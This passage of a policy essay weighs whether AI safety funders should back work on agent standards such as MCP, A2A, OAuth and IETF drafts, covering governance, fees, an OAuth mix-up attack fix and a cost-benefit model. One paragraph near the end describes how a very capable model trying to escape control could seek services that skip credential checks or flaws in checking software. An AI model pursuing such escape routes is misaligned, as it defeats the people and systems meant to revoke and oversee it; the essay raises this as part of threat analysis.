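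Companies would need the second half of this text more than they did with EME. A researcher can test a browser's decryption module on a private computer, but an agent may act on other people's systems. If a test sends 200 false bookings to a hotel, the hotel has a legitimate complaint, and it probably hasn't signed the covenant. Researchers should use simulated services for tests like this, or get the hotel's permission first. For the details of reporting, a working group could draw on *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published with British, Dutch and Japanese counterparts.

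The covenant would be hard to adopt at the IETF, where most of the agent drafts are, because people take part as individuals and cannot make such a promise for their employers. W3C and the OpenID Foundation could adopt it more easily because they already require organisations to sign intellectual property agreements. At W3C, it would fit naturally in the charter of the first working group on agents.

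## Agent protocols run by industry consortia and open-source foundations

Developers released agent protocols without waiting for W3C or the IETF to charter a group on agents. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools, and Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to one another. MCP and A2A are now the most widely used agent protocols. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. MCP moved to the Linux Foundation that December, when the foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), and A2A moved into AAIF in August 2026. Anyone can read and comment on both specifications on GitHub, but the people who make the final decisions mostly work for large technology companies.

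### What the two protocols cover

On the Lisbon trip, the traveller's agent could use MCP to check her calendar and search an airline's fares. Each service would run an MCP server, which describes its tools (such as "search flights") in a common format so that any agent can call them. Her agent would use A2A to pass the hotel booking to the travel company's agent, which publishes an "agent card" listing what it can do and how to contact it. Her agent reads the card and sends the task. More than 150 organisations now back A2A, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

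MCP takes its authorisation rules from OAuth. The agent's software is the OAuth client, the MCP server checks tokens, and a separate authorisation server issues them, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. Early versions of the specification did not make this separation clear. In April, Aaron Parecki objected in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (Parecki, 2025) that the diagrams showed the MCP server handling authorisation itself, which he considered unnecessary. Parecki works for the identity company Okta and later co-wrote the WIMSE draft on agent authentication. The project addressed his objection in its version of 18 June, eleven weeks later. Parecki (2025) thanked the many participants in the discussions and noted that the new version also required clients to name the service they want a token for. This allows an airline's server, for example, to refuse a token meant for a calendar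 service.

A2A's agent card lists the sign-in methods an agent accepts, which may include OAuth. Both protocols largely rely on OAuth and the services themselves to narrow or revoke delegated authority.

### Seats and prices at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) had 190 member organisations in May 2026 (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026) and 305 by October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The table lists AAIF's dues for Linux Foundation members. Other organisations pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

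| Tier | Dues | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Nominating candidates for a shared board seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000–75,000, by number of employees | Joining working groups, nominating people to committees |
| Associate | Free for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | Joining and proposing working groups, but no vote |

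The Agentic AI Foundation's eight Platinum members are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Bloomberg and Block. No more Platinum places are available, so even a rich non-profit could not join them. According to the foundation, each of the eight also has a seat on the Technical Committee, which Anthropic chairs and Microsoft co-chairs. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews applications.

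*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that anyone can watch the committee's fortnightly meetings. Nalley, who works for AWS and chairs the board, also describes seven working groups, including ones on identity and trust, security and privacy, and observability and traceability. Members at every level can take part in these groups, but Platinum and Gold members chair them.

Public-interest organisations have started to join the Agentic AI Foundation. Consumer Reports became an Associate member this spring, as TechIntelPro reported, and NIST and the Mozilla Corporation had done the same by October. In September the Gates Foundation became the first philanthropic organisation to join and took a seat on the board, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation*. The Gates Foundation wants agent standards to take account of low-income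 countries, and is paying for people from across Africa to attend an MCP conference in Nairobi. It is a Gold member, which at the list price costs more than a full-time standards specialist for a year.

AAIF's prices drew criticism as soon as it opened. On a W3C mailing list, Melvin Carvalho wrote that it looked like a "pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied with a link to W3C's own fees and said that they mostly pay for staff. W3C does charge its members, but they don't have to pay $350,000 to be guaranteed a vote, as AAIF members do.

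### Who decides what goes into MCP

Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, three ranks of maintainers, rather than AAIF's board, edit MCP. Maintainers look after particular areas, Core Maintainers decide on changes to the specification, and Lead Maintainers can veto any decision. Their official title is "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a common joke title in open-source software. Both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion in April. The six other Core Maintainers include Nick Cooper of OpenAI, who also sits on AAIF's board, and Clare Liguori of AWS.

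Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol hold their posts as individuals and keep them if they change employers. One reason for this rule, according to the proposal behind it, is to prevent "capture by any single organization." A company can't claim a seat when its employee leaves, but Anthropic employs both people with a veto. Those two also appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, and only they can propose changes to the governance rules. Such a change needs the support of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the approval of the Linux Foundation company that holds the project.

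*Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* gives eight named companies, including Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, one seat each on the steering committee. No single employer controls A2A in the way Anthropic could control MCP, but the committee has no seat for an independent expert.

### How someone proposes a change

Anyone could start a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) by posting an issue on GitHub when Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced the system. The current procedure, in Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, has more steps:

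1. The author takes the idea to the MCP working group that covers the subject and persuades it to sponsor the proposal.
2. The author writes the proposal and builds a working prototype.
3. The working group's representative puts it on the agenda of the Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks.
4. They accept it, reject it or return it with comments.
5. For an accepted change, the author adds the specification text and finishes a reference implementation.

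If a proposed change to MCP affects how software behaves, every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal has to match a test or a documented exception before the change is final. The IETF has no such general requirement. For a safety researcher, this is one of MCP's best features, because a rule on revocation would come with a test that people could run on real products.

Making a proposal doesn't require AAIF membership or a fee. But someone who isn't a member of the project's GitHub organisation has to ask a working-group leader or the sponsor to open the formal request. If a proposal has no sponsor after 180 days, the Core Maintainers close it as dormant, though the author can revive it by finding a sponsor later. Proposals outside the project's roadmap wait longer and have to meet a higher standard. An author can revise and resubmit a rejected proposal or write a competing one.

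Under the Model Context Protocol contributor ladder, a Member who keeps contributing can become a Maintainer after six months, and usually a Core Maintainer after another six. A specialist on a three-year grant could in principle reach a deciding role, though the existing maintainers would have to want that.

Every Model Context Protocol proposal must describe its security implications, even if there are none, but the proposal template has no heading for privacy. One finished proposal covers passing trace identifiers between systems. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn in their AUDIT draft that this kind of identifier could let services track a user. A privacy group could ask for a privacy heading without building a technical prototype.

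### A fix for mix-up attacks

In a mix-up attack, a criminal tricks a program into sending a login code to the wrong server. Suppose the traveller's agent receives codes from every authorisation server at one web address, and a criminal has set up a server that looks like her airline's. The agent sends her to the criminal's server, which redirects her to the airline's real approval page. She approves, and the airline sends a one-time code to the agent. The agent treats the code as coming from the criminal's server and sends it there to exchange for a token. The criminal can then use the code to get into her airline account.

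Emily Lauber, a product manager at Microsoft, ran the MCP working group on mix-up attacks. Her *Mix Up Attacks in MCP* explains that MCP is especially exposed because clients deal with many authorisation servers and often don't know in advance which ones they will use. Her *SEP-2468* (2026) proposed that each server include its identity in its reply. For example, an agent that expects a reply from a criminal's server would stop if the reply carried an airline's name instead.

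Lauber submitted the proposal on 25 March 2026. Paul Carleton, a Core Maintainer who works for Anthropic, sponsored it, and Parecki was among the reviewers. The Core Maintainers accepted it on 5 May, and the project merged it on 17 May, 53 days after submission. The change went into the version dated 28 July with five other improvements to authorisation, according to Duende Software (2026).

The IETF's draft on agent authentication took about eight months just to get from its first text to adoption by a working group. But this comparison overstates MCP's speed, because the IETF draft covers the whole subject of authenticating agents, whereas Lauber's proposal reused a single check that the IETF had already standardised in *RFC 9207*. The 53 days also leave out much of the work, since people had known about mix-up attacks since 2016 and engineers were discussing MCP's need for the check by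 December 2025.

A fairer comparison is with OAuth 2.1, the planned revision of OAuth. Lauber's slides list whether to require the same check there as an open question. MCP moved faster on this point, but the decision was easier because MCP already required authorisation servers to publish the information that clients need for the check. Many ordinary OAuth services do not publish it.

The result is also weaker than it could be. Clients MUST check the server's identity if they receive it, but the rule for servers is only that they SHOULD send it. If the airline's server doesn't send it, the attack may still work. Lauber expects the rule for servers to become a MUST eventually.

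Larger changes to MCP take longer. The proposal to make the protocol stateless, so that a server doesn't have to remember earlier requests, is dated June 2025 and appears to have reached a release only in July 2026.

### How MCP compares with the formal bodies

| | IETF | W3C | OpenID Foundation | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open access** | Anyone can join lists and submit drafts | Anyone can comment or join community groups; working groups are for members and invited experts | Anyone who signs the intellectual property agreement can contribute | Anyone can comment; a proposal needs a sponsor |
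| **Price of a vote** | No votes | $7,900 a year for a US non-profit | $50 for an individual, $250 for a non-profit | Not for sale; Lead Maintainers appoint the voters |
| **Patents** | Participants must disclose relevant patents they know of, but need not license them free | Working-group participants promise free licences | Contributors promise not to enforce necessary patents | Contributors license patents covering their own contributions |
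| **Speed** | Median of 1,170 days from first draft to RFC in 2020 | Nearly three years for Decentralized Identifiers | Drafting, then a 60-day review and a vote | 53 days for the mix-up fix |
| **Recourse** | Appeals to the area director, IESG and IAB | Formal objection, decided by the Council if necessary | Members can vote against the final text | Some appeals to Core Maintainers; Lead Maintainers have the last word |
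| **Required review** | Security section; authors must be able to explain how they considered mass monitoring | Groups must seek privacy, security and accessibility reviews | Public review before the vote | Security section; tests for changes in behaviour |

MCP's patent terms come from the Apache License 2.0, a license designed for software. A company that contributes a feature licenses its patents on that feature, but one that only attends meetings makes no patent commitment. W3C's policy better protects a small non-profit that wants to build its own implementation of a standard, because the policy also binds working-group participants who write none of the text.

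The Decentralized Identity Foundation, another industry body, has a Trusted AI Agents Working Group, which looks at how agents can use decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials to prove who gave them authority. Juan Caballero represented it at AAIF's European conference in September. Caballero's *Reflections on AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe 2026* (2026) describes a "curious kind of trade-show" where most main-stage talks were sponsored but there was plenty of room for conversations in the corridors. A public-interest group might therefore learn more from talking to people there than from the programme.

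The FIDO Alliance, whose members developed passkeys, is working on secure ways for people to approve what an agent does or buys for them. The WIMSE draft leaves open how to get a user's approval halfway through a task, and this work could help. But paying members do most of FIDO's technical work, so a non-profit without a budget would find FIDO harder to influence than the IETF.

### Quick changes and refusals

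Supporters of open repositories can cite Parecki, whose blog post led to changes in the specification within eleven weeks. Parecki didn't need a committee seat, and the IETF would hardly have revised a standard so fast. The emphasis on prototypes also suits researchers who can code, since a working demonstration may persuade maintainers faster than months of email.

But neither Parecki nor Lauber was much of an outsider. Both worked for companies that sell identity services, and both proposed changes that made MCP safer with little burden on the companies using it. If a safety researcher proposed a more burdensome rule, such as requiring MCP servers to reject revoked tokens within a minute, a working group might decline to sponsor it. The Core Maintainers can sponsor a proposal themselves, but according to the guidelines, they generally won't.

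Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules for groups, if a working-group leader closes a researcher's proposal, the researcher can appeal to the Core Maintainers. The leader must document the reasons, and Lead Maintainers should explain their decisions publicly, so the researcher should at least get an answer. Nobody outside the project would review that answer. At the IETF, Bernstein lost his appeals, but the Internet Architecture Board found fault with the area director's account of the dispute. MCP has nobody assigned to review its Lead Maintainers' accounts in this way.

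The researcher could also copy the specification and publish a stricter version, which the licence permits. The stricter version would achieve little unless the companies behind popular agents adopted it, and staff at several of those companies had just refused the change.

MCP's process is therefore a good way to get an easy security fix into widely used software, but there is little evidence that it works for requirements companies would rather avoid. A public-interest participant whose request would be burdensome for companies is probably better off at the IETF or W3C, where another body can at least review a refusal.

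### How the consortia and the IETF divide the work

At the agentproto session in Vienna, the proponents placed their work above the transport protocols that carry data and below MCP and A2A. The consortia would keep control of the messages that agents and tools exchange, and the IETF would provide a common way to manage long conversations between them. OAuth and WIMSE would continue to handle identity and authorisation.

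MCP's developers are taking part in the IETF's agentproto work. According to the draft IETF minutes, "David (from MCP)", probably Soria Parra, had proposed an edit to the agentproto charter, which one proponent took as a sign of willingness to cooperate. But Maxwell Gerber pointed out that MCP was about to remove sessions from its protocol and asked how agentproto's proposed session layer would fit with it. Jonathan Rosenberg thought MCP's difficulties with sessions showed why a new protocol was needed.

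A2A overlaps with agentproto too. Parisa Foroughi noted that A2A already has an identifier shared by agents working towards the same goal. Brian Trammell suggested that an IETF group could define what such an identifier means and let A2A use the definition. Sam Betts hoped the group would also adopt the terms AAIF was developing for agents.

The division is clearest in authorisation, where the IETF writes general mechanisms and MCP decides which ones its users must implement. MCP also has an interest group on authorisation, which, according to its charter, collects reports of where the OAuth standards fall short in practice. A researcher who wants no token to outlive its parent could first try to get the rule into an OAuth or WIMSE document, even as an option, and then ask MCP to make it compulsory and write the test. Lauber's fix followed the same path, but MCP adopted the check about four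 years after the IETF published it in 2022.

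## Whether agent standards work is a good use of AI safety effort

Lauber's fix for MCP took 53 days, but most safety requests will occupy a specialist for much longer. Someone who spends a year getting a revocation rule into OAuth cannot spend that year testing new models for dangerous abilities, researching how to make them behave well, or helping legislators write a law. Even if agent standards matter a great deal, that person may be more useful doing other work.

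### How scarce the people are

Roughly 1,100 people are estimated to have worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did policy or other non-technical work. The estimate excludes people who split their time between safety and other AI research, and no reliable total for 2026 seems to exist. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Four leading AI companies had about 373 safety staff between them early this year, or 3.4% of their employees.

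Nobody seems to have counted how many of these people work on agent standards, but the attendance list from the agentproto session in Vienna suggests that very few do.

Three full-time specialists would be less than 0.3% of the 1,100, so headcount is not much of an obstacle. Finding suitable people is harder, because a good specialist understands security, can argue about policy and needs little supervision, and AI safety employers already struggle to hire such people. A funder could instead hire an identity engineer from industry and teach them about AI risk, which would take money but no safety researcher. A grantmaker would still have to find and assess the candidate. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so their time may be harder to get than the roughly $179,000 that a specialist costs.

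The main alternatives to standards work are model evaluations, alignment research and legislation. If an evaluation finds a dangerous flaw in a model, the developer may fix it for every agent built on that model, or may release the model anyway. Alignment research could improve how agents behave even on websites with no access controls, but nobody knows which projects will succeed. A law can force companies to adopt protections they would rather avoid.

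Legislation and standards also support each other, because a law that requires revocation needs a workable technical method to refer to. According to Digital Watch's *Internet Standards and Frontier Technologies* (2026), Bruna Martins de Santos of WITNESS, a group that helps people record human rights abuses on video, argued at a conference session in May that even voluntary standards influence later regulation and how companies interpret it.

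### Reasons to take part now

Choices in widely used standards last a long time. OAuth is nearly two decades old, and Flanagan follows its working group closely because so much of the internet depends on the standard. An agent rule added to OAuth this year could still be in use in the 2040s. In *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2025) wanted developers to agree on a small set of common standards before incompatible agent systems became normal. They compared the danger to messaging apps, where a WhatsApp user generally cannot write to someone on Signal.

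But a choice lasts only if people use the standard. Sharma and colleagues also cite OSI, an official family of networking standards that lost to the simpler TCP/IP. A specialist who starts now has already missed some lasting choices, such as the 2020 OAuth rule that stops a service from refusing a request because of an earlier agent in the chain.

The lack of safety specialists in these bodies is another argument for sending one. The first could take up the most useful requests that nobody else is making, such as a shutdown contact for each agent, while a tenth would find few such requests left. The absence could also mean that safety organisations considered this work and preferred something else, but none seems to have published a comparison of the options.

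The text is also still fairly easy to change, since AUDIT's scope was open for discussion at the IETF as recently as November. In the WIMSE draft, changing SHOULD to MUST would turn a recommendation into a requirement, but the specialist would have to stay involved long enough to keep the change from being reversed.

Finally, traceability and revocation help against several kinds of risk. Whether an agent overspends because of an error, manipulation or a goal of its own, the hotel needs to be able to refuse it, and someone needs to find out who was responsible. A safety researcher can therefore support these features without predicting which risk will be worst.

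Agent standards would help least against a very capable model that was trying to escape control. Such a model could look for services that don't check credentials, or for flaws in the software that checks them. The standards offer most protection against common, moderate harms, whereas many AI safety funders care mainly about rare catastrophes. For those funders, this is probably the most serious weakness in the case for standards work.

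### Objections to the work

By the time the IETF finishes a rule, every company using MCP and A2A may have settled on a different practice. But *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) argues that identity remains unsettled, because it is often unclear whose token a service should receive after a request has passed through several agents. A mistake here can create a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

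Sharma and colleagues compared eight agent protocols and projects and found that some used OAuth or decentralized identifiers for authentication, while others used their own methods or left authentication unspecified. The objection is therefore fairly strong for message formats and weaker for delegation. A specialist should follow both MCP and OAuth, so they can bring a rule agreed in one to the other.

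**Optional features often go unused.** DNSSEC adds signatures to the domain name system so software can detect forged answers. Peter Thomassen, who sits on a security committee at ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, told the May session that fewer than 10% had deployed it. Another speaker, Suncica Rosic, cited a figure that roughly 40% of attempts involving an outside DNS operator failed because the domain's owner could not complete all the steps.

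Incentives can make a large difference to adoption. Thomassen said that registries in the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland offer discounts for DNSSEC, and that about 50% to 70% of their domains have adopted it. These countries may differ from others in other ways, so the discounts may not explain the whole gap.

According to Digital Watch, Thomassen also blamed DNSSEC's poor reputation on supporters who promoted it about a decade ago, before it had good automatic tools. Operators made mistakes and concluded that it was dangerous. Thomassen advised planning for automation while writing a standard and promoting the standard only once the tools work. Safety researchers could follow this advice by writing a free software library that handles revocation for developers, which might do more good than spending the same year in meetings.

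**Security engineers may add the same protections anyway.** Flanagan observes that the standards community has worked on authentication, delegation, accountability and privacy for decades, and engineers have already proposed AUDIT and several overlapping drafts on delegation.

This objection holds for features that companies want for themselves, such as a way to tell which agent made a mistake. Companies have less reason to add a shutdown contact that strangers can use or a strict deadline for revocation. Outsiders could make the most difference on these features, but these are also harder to get into a standard.

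Standards control an agent's access but not its aims. Reyzelman (2026) writes in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity layer for agents will let a site identify who is requesting access but not determine whether to grant it. No token format will stop an agent from misusing valid authority, though better evaluations or training might.

Limits on access reduce the damage when training fails, which is a good reason to put some effort into them as well as into alignment research. But it would be a poor reason to move many people out of alignment research, because the limits do nothing on open websites like the Philadelphia police's tip line.

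Tracing can become surveillance, because services that can link an agent's requests could learn a great deal about its user. Flanagan thinks it would be unfortunate to recreate cross-site tracking after so much effort to limit it on the web.

Safety researchers can avoid part of this conflict by requesting shorter token lifetimes, narrower permissions and spending limits, which restrict an agent without revealing its user's name to more people. Permanent identifiers or unlimited logs would be much harder to justify.

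### A simple model of the benefit

Suppose a specialist spends a year trying to add one safety feature to a standard. The expected benefit is roughly:

benefit = a × s × m × V

Here a is the chance that the group adopts the text, s is the share of agents that implement it, m is the chance that the feature would otherwise be missing, and V is the value of having it in every agent. With illustrative inputs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.25:

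0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25 × V = 0.03V

The specialist's year would be worth about 3% of the value of universal use, or about 0.4% if the feature is optional and only 5% of agents implement it.

There is some evidence for each input. Gurshabad Grover's review of the domain-name draft led to new wording on two of five main requests, so 0.3 is plausible for a, although that draft never became an RFC. DNSSEC suggests s could be anywhere from under 10% to about 70%. The overlapping drafts on delegation suggest m is low for features engineers already want.

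The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Input | Low value | Benefit | High value | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption (a) | 0.1 | 0.01V | 0.6 | 0.06V |
| Share that implement (s) | 0.05 | 0.004V | 0.7 | 0.053V |
| Chance it would be missing (m) | 0.1 | 0.012V | 0.6 | 0.072V |

Across these ranges, the share of agents that implement the feature matters most, changing the benefit about fourteenfold, compared with sixfold for each of the other two factors. V is even more uncertain and could be negative. If a tracing feature harmed privacy more than it helped safety, for example, wider adoption would make things worse.

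The inputs also depend on one another. Engineers readily accept a cheap fix, but somebody else would probably have proposed it. A burdensome rule would be missing without outside pressure, but few groups will accept it and few companies will implement it. These guesses show the effect:

| Request | a | s | m | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the server's identity to prevent mix-up attacks | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.024V |
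| Let no token outlive its parent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.08V |
| Reject revoked tokens within one minute | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009V |

V differs for each request. The one-minute rule would stop rogue agents faster, but it would be the better choice only if it were worth about nine times as much as the parent-token rule. On these numbers, a specialist should look for rules that cost companies a little and that nobody else is promoting.

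Comparing standards work with evaluations requires similar guesses. Suppose a person-year of testing has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw before a model's release, the developer would fix it half the time, and there is a 50% chance nobody else would have found it. If W is the value of fixing the flaw, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × W, or 0.025W. If 40% of agents implement the standard, the standards work is better when V is more than about 0.8 times W. If only 5% do, V has to be nearly seven times W.

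A funder could replace these numbers with better ones, but would still need a reason to expect wide use of the feature. A commitment from one large agent developer to implement it would be a stronger reason than ten more supporters on a mailing list.

### If AI moves faster than the standards

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group's members give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

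Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that below 4%. They published quickly and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors.

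IETF standards take much longer. At the median pace of just over three years, the agent authentication draft that began in January 2026 would become an RFC in about March 2029. Companies often implement a draft before it is final, and MCP can change within months, so a specialist could still achieve something by 2027. But the most dangerous systems in this forecast would be doing research inside the companies that built them. Those companies can restrict their own agents without waiting for a common standard, and a rule for hotels and airlines would do little to make them do so.

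Lifland and colleagues conclude that companies urgently need to pause or slow frontier development, ideally followed by an international agreement. A funder who accepts their forecast should probably put an extra person-year into advancing those goals, or into controlling AI systems inside companies, rather than into standards work.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but still count as "normal" technologies.

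Standards work looks much better if Kapoor and colleagues are right. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't rely on every model being aligned. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected of these defences. A hotel that can cut off a misbehaving agent, whichever model runs it, has some of that resilience. There would also be time for this feature to spread, which matters because security standards can spread slowly. DNSSEC is still uncommon a decade after its supporters' big push.

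The two groups rely on different evidence about AI research. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers rejected papers that AI agents had produced. METR estimated how much AI speeds up a laboratory staffed by human researchers. Both findings could be correct, so neither shows how soon AI could replace those researchers.

Funders who are unsure whether the fast case will happen can adjust the model for its probability. If a standard would be worth nothing in that case, a 50% chance of it cuts the benefit from 0.03V to 0.015V, and an 80% chance cuts it to 0.006V. Funders could reduce this loss by favouring work that is useful sooner, such as an MCP rule with a test that developers can run next year. AI may also help companies implement standards faster, but people with conflicting interests will still need time to agree on the text.

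### Cheaper ways to take part

Safety organisations could begin with a shared requirements document, without each hiring a standards specialist. It would list perhaps eight features that agent standards should include, with suggested wording for each, and might take three person-months to write. An engineer at any company could then cite the list in a working group, and a reviewer could check a new draft against it in a day. The wording has to be as specific as Grover's successful objections were. The document would have no effect by itself, since no working group has to read it.

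One specialist could act for many safety organisations. Researchers would explain how agents fail, and the specialist would turn their concerns into draft text and stay in the group to defend it. If ten organisations shared the cost, each would pay about $18,000 a year. They would have to agree on priorities first, or the specialist would spend much of the year settling their disagreements. They would also depend heavily on one person, who might leave soon after gaining the editors' trust.

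Reviewing charters offers a better return for each hour of work. Suppose a one-week review has only a 5% chance of leading to a safety feature in the finished standard, and the other inputs stay the same:

0.05 × 0.4 × 0.25 × V = 0.005V

The specialist's year on one feature was worth 0.03V, or about 0.0006V a week, so the review would be around eight times as productive per week. But there are few charters to review: AUDIT and agentproto are the obvious ones now, and W3C may propose a working group on agents later. Somebody also has to write the feature even after a successful review.

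Allying with privacy groups would give safety researchers some of the experience they lack. CDT's staff, for instance, know how to get a change through W3C, while safety researchers know more about how a manipulated agent might behave. Together they could ask for short-lived tokens, limits on how long companies keep logs, and a separate identifier for each service unless a single one is essential. If support from privacy groups raised the chance of adoption from 0.3 to 0.45, the benefit in the model would rise from 0.03V to 0.045V. An alliance would also reduce the risk that safety researchers win a tracing feature and privacy groups then spend a year trying to remove it.

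The partners would still disagree about some things, especially who may identify an agent's user after an incident. They should agree on what compromise they would accept before they approach a working group. EFF and CDT failed to do this over video copy protection. A rights group can also work directly with companies, as WITNESS does in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, where technology and media companies develop ways to show where a picture or video came from.

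The charter reviews and the requirements document would be a sensible first commitment, and together they need about four months of one person's time. Funders could then pay for a shared specialist if a large agent developer agreed to build at least one of the features. If none agreed, the model's 5% row would be the realistic one, and the specialist's salary would probably do more good if spent on evaluations or on work towards a law requiring the feature.
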